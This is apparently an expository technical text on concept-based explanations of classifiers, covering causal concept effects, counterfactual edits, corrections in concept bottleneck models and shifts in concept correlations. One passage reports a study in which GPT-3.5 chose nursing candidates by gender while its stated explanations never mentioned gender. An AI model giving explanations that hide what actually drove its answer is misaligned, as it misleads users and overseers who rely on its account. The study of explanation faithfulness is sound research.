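Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, gave the fixed-others effect a formal definition for image classifiers:

CaCE = E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 1)] − E[*f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 0)]

Here *f*(*I*) is the classifier's output for image *I*, and E is the average over images. "Do" means setting concept *C* to the given value while leaving every other concept as it was. Without "do", the formula gives the difference in average output between images with the concept and images without it, which is the others-follow effect.

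To measure the causal concept effect, one needs pairs of inputs that differ in only one concept. Goyal and colleagues generated such pairs from images of a single red or green bar. The classifier's task was to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the researchers recoloured each bar without changing its position or width:

| Horizontal bars that are red | Vertical bars that are red | Causal effect of colour | Difference of averages | TCAV score |
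|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If the two classes are equally common, a perfect classifier that ignored colour would produce differences between averages of 0.20, 0.64, 0.96 and 0.98. The measured differences are nearly the same, so we can learn almost nothing from them about whether the classifier used colour. TCAV scores are on a different scale, but a score of 0.76 is misleading for a colour that had no effect.

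Real photographs rarely come in such pairs, so Goyal and colleagues trained a generative model to produce them, using the same random input twice with the concept switched on and then off. On the bars, its estimates were within 0.05 of the true effects. A second version, which edited existing images, gave much lower estimates, such as 0.30 where the true effect was 0.58.

Like other image generators, this one can learn the correlation it is supposed to remove, and the researchers acknowledge that it might draw cars when it should draw bicycles. They suggest checking that the class label has a large effect and that a random, meaningless concept has none. Neither check would detect a generator that mixes up two correlated concepts, because the meaningless concept is independent of everything else.

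Anyone who changes one concept while keeping everything else fixed must also decide what "everything else" includes. To find the effect of "male" on a classifier for doctors, Goyal and colleagues would ideally replace each man with a woman in the same clothes and position. If the classifier relies on clothes that mostly men wear in the training photographs, this edit would show little effect of "male", because the clothes stay the same.

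For text, *CEBaB* (2022) provides pairs of examples for comparing the actual change in a model's predictions with the change that an explanation method predicts. The methods tested included TCAV and Concept-Shap, and most couldn't beat a simple baseline.

### Removing a concept that the model can infer

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of changing one concept while holding the others fixed, to check whether language models' explanations mention the concepts that affect their answers. A second language model edited the questions, either replacing a concept's value or removing it, with instructions to keep everything else the same.

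Replacement can work well. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose whether a man or a woman was better qualified for a nursing job. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. After the researchers swapped the candidates' genders without changing their ages or skills, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time, though its explanations never mentioned gender.

Removing a concept is less reliable than replacing it. If names and races are correlated in a language model's training data, the model may still infer a person's race from the name after an edit deletes the race. The measured effect of race will then be too small. Matton and colleagues expect this to be less of a problem with replacement, because the model can use the race stated in the edited text instead of inferring it from the name.

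They suspect that inference of this kind distorted their results for a medical question about a young woman with anorexia. Deleting the statement that she was anorexic hardly changed any model's answers, although the models' explanations always mentioned her eating disorder. But the question still described her calling herself fat and refusing meals, so the models could probably work out the diagnosis. The measurement therefore made the explanations look unfaithful when they may have been accurate.

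Removing a concept and replacing it can also measure different things. One question described a low-income man who had asked for help and a rich man, and asked which was incompetent. The models almost always declined to choose. When the researchers deleted the mentions of wealth, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. When they instead swapped which man was rich, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose the man who had asked for help, even though he was now the rich one. The deletion tested whether mentioning wealth affected the answer, and the swap tested whether it mattered which man was rich.

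The edits sometimes changed too much or too little. Matton and colleagues checked 50 edited questions from each of their two datasets and found errors in 6% of the questions about social bias and 10% of the medical ones. In one case, an edit meant to swap the races of a Black man and a White woman also swapped their sexes, so it could not isolate the effect of race.

### Concepts that cannot vary separately

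Even a better editor couldn't change one concept alone when concepts exclude each other. A bird can't be both small and medium-sized, so changing a medium bird to "small" must also switch "medium" off. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may fail in such cases. They also give a version for concepts with several values, which compares two values at a time. The effect of "small" then depends on whether it is compared with "medium" or "large".

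According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), concept bottleneck models typically split a concept with several categories, such as size, into separate yes-or-no concepts. A user can then create an impossible combination by setting "small" to 1 and leaving "medium" at 1, even though no bird can be both. In *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2024) avoid this by sorting the 112 bird attributes into 28 groups, each made up of mutually exclusive attributes, and correcting a whole group at a time.

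When one concept implies another, only some changes are possible. Every red fruit is coloured, so we can't remove "coloured" and keep "red". We can remove "red" and keep "coloured", but only by choosing another colour. The result depends on that choice, because an apple classifier may respond differently to green and blue.

Other concepts could vary separately but never do in the data. Every stop sign in a dataset may be octagonal and carry the word "stop", while no other sign has either. Here are four rules that give identical outputs on all the real signs, with the change in output when someone edits a stop sign:

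| The model outputs 1 for | Octagon removed | Word removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any octagon | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Any sign with the word | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Signs with either | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Signs with both | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The others-follow effect, in the last column, is the same for all four rules. The fixed-others effects differ between the rules, but measuring them requires signs that the model never saw in training. The model's response to a round sign saying "stop" is a fact about the model, but the training data did not determine what that response should be, so two networks trained on the same signs could respond differently.

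In the third row, changing one concept at a time makes each seem irrelevant, because the other is enough on its own. The anorexia question may be an example. Matton and colleagues suggest changing correlated concepts, such as race and name, together. This would show that the pair matters, but not how much each concept contributes.

### Separate detectors or modelled relations

The choice between the two effects also arises when a person corrects a concept bottleneck model. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, setting one concept to its true value leaves the other concept predictions unchanged. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that this wastes information. If a user says that a bird's main colour is yellow, the model should also raise its predicted probability of a yellow crown.

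Correcting concepts one by one takes a lot of work. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* cites a policy for choosing which concept to correct next that halved the prediction error after an average of 12 corrections, compared with 43 when concepts were chosen at random.

The model of Vandenhirtz and colleagues predicts a joint distribution over the logits of all the concepts, including how they vary together. After one correction, every other logit moves by

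shift of *j* = (covariance of *i* and *j* / variance of *i*) × shift of *i*

where *i* is the corrected concept. Suppose the logits for "red" and "round" each have a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.6. If a correction raises the logit for "red" by 3, the logit for "round" rises by 1.8. A probability of 0.5 for "round" then becomes 0.86. The method limits the size of the first shift so that one correction doesn't override what the model found in the image.

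Before any corrections, the new model classified 69.9% of bird photographs correctly, compared with 67.7% for a standard bottleneck with hard outputs. Its accuracy also rose faster than that of the other models tested over the first few corrections. An autoregressive model, which predicts each concept from the ones before it, matched or exceeded its accuracy once users had corrected nearly every concept, but was 15 times slower at test time.

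Vandenhirtz and colleagues concede that their method's memory use grows with the square of the number of concepts, and that it doesn't account for users' uncertainty. If a user makes a wrong correction, the model will spread the error to related concepts.

Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a small network to an existing bottleneck. After a user corrects some concepts, the network updates the rest without overwriting the user's values. On birds, the bottleneck reached its best accuracy of 93.9% after about 16 corrections, rather than 24 without the network. On animal photographs, it reached 98% after 12 rather than 19.

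The gains were small on celebrity faces, where the researchers used only eight attributes, some of them noisy. The added network also worked less well when the policy for ordering corrections differed between training and testing. The results for birds are probably due in part to the species-level labels, because a few corrections can identify the species, which determines the remaining concepts. For a Blue Jay with a yellow crown, the same updates could replace correct predictions with wrong ones.

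Raman, who also led the research on locality, goes further in the 2024 study with Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik. They treat it as a fault if a model's concept vectors don't reflect which concepts occur together. When each digit had its own colour, they expected each digit's vector to be closest to its colour's vector. In concept embedding models, this failed for 13% of concepts on average, though the figure varied widely between runs. Someone who wants distinct detectors might see those failures as a good sign.

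The correction method fills in each missing concept from the corrected concepts most similar to it. Measuring similarity by how often the labels occur together improved accuracy on birds when users had corrected between 20% and 80% of the concepts. Using concept activation vectors or the vectors of concept embedding models instead reduced accuracy by up to 10%.

In another experiment, Raman and colleagues varied how often digit and colour matched, from 0% to 100% of the images. As matches became more frequent, the models predicted both the concepts and the final label more accurately, and corrections became more effective. The researchers explain that colour gives the model a second source of information about the digit, which also makes colour a proxy for the digit. The improvement is real while the match holds, but it isn't evidence that the models recognise digits any better.

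The argument for separate detectors is that a user can read and correct each one alone. If "round" rises because a user corrected "red", its new value is partly inferred from colour, not just from the shape in the image. An explanation that cites "round" may then count the same evidence twice. However, separate detectors make more work for the user and produce lists of concepts that contradict each other. Verghese and colleagues also showed that changing one concept and leaving the rest alone can make the answer worse if the detectors are impure.

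These positions are easier to reconcile if a separate part of the model represents the relations between concepts. Singhi and colleagues can train their network after the bottleneck, so a user can compare each detector's original output with the updated one. One version of Vandenhirtz and colleagues' model uses a single table of relations for the whole dataset, which people can inspect and possibly edit. However, a separate part for the relations doesn't prevent a "round" detector from learning to respond to colour, in which case its output doesn't show how much came from shape.

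### Corrections when the data change

A model that uses relations between concepts depends on those relations staying the same. To see how much is at stake, suppose a "round" detector is right on a random 70% of pictures and a user has confirmed each fruit's colour. A model that combines both sources in the best way for the original thousand pictures will always follow colour, which is right 80% of the time. These are the calculated accuracies for "round" if the correlation then changes:

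| Correlation in the new pictures | Detector alone | Detector and colour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, as in training | 70% | 80% |
| 0 | 70% | 50% |
| −0.6 | 70% | 20% |

If the detector were right 90% of the time, adding colour would never change its yes-or-no answer at the original correlation. Relations can therefore help most, and harm most, when detectors are weak. The experiments of Raman and colleagues fit this pattern. Their method helped more when the bird model had less training, and they used only 10% of the digit images because models trained on all of them left nothing to correct.

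None of the three studies reports a test in which the correlations between concepts differ from those in training. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, did test corrections on changed data, but the change they describe in most detail is added noise, which doesn't affect which concepts occur together. With every concept corrected, an ordinary bottleneck was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, because a correction replaces each unit's output with a constant and nothing from the noisy image remains.

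Concept embedding models did much worse on the noisy images even after every correction, because their vectors still carried image information that the noise had corrupted. The researchers list autoregressive models among the designs with this weakness, so some models that represent relations may be vulnerable for a second reason. Their model, MixCEM, gives each concept a constant vector plus a part that depends on the image, and shrinks the image-dependent part when the concept prediction is uncertain.

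They also propose a minimum standard for corrections on any data. After a user corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible guess from those concepts alone. That guess is based on the real data distribution, so it assumes the other concepts change with the corrected ones as they usually do. For example, the best guess about a fruit from "red" alone relies on most red fruit being round. Using this standard therefore requires assuming which correlations will last.

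*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) tested a change in correlation directly, though not with a model that spreads corrections. Most training pictures of beds also showed cats, while the test pictures showed beds with dogs. When the researchers set the misleading concepts to zero without retraining, a linear concept bottleneck collapsed, possibly because a linear layer can give correlated concepts large weights that offset each other. Removing one concept then leaves the other's weight unbalanced.

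When the data change, someone with a few hundred newly labelled examples can compare an explicit table of concept relations with the new correlations and update it without retraining the detectors. Detectors that have learned the old relations must be retrained on new examples in which the concepts occur separately.
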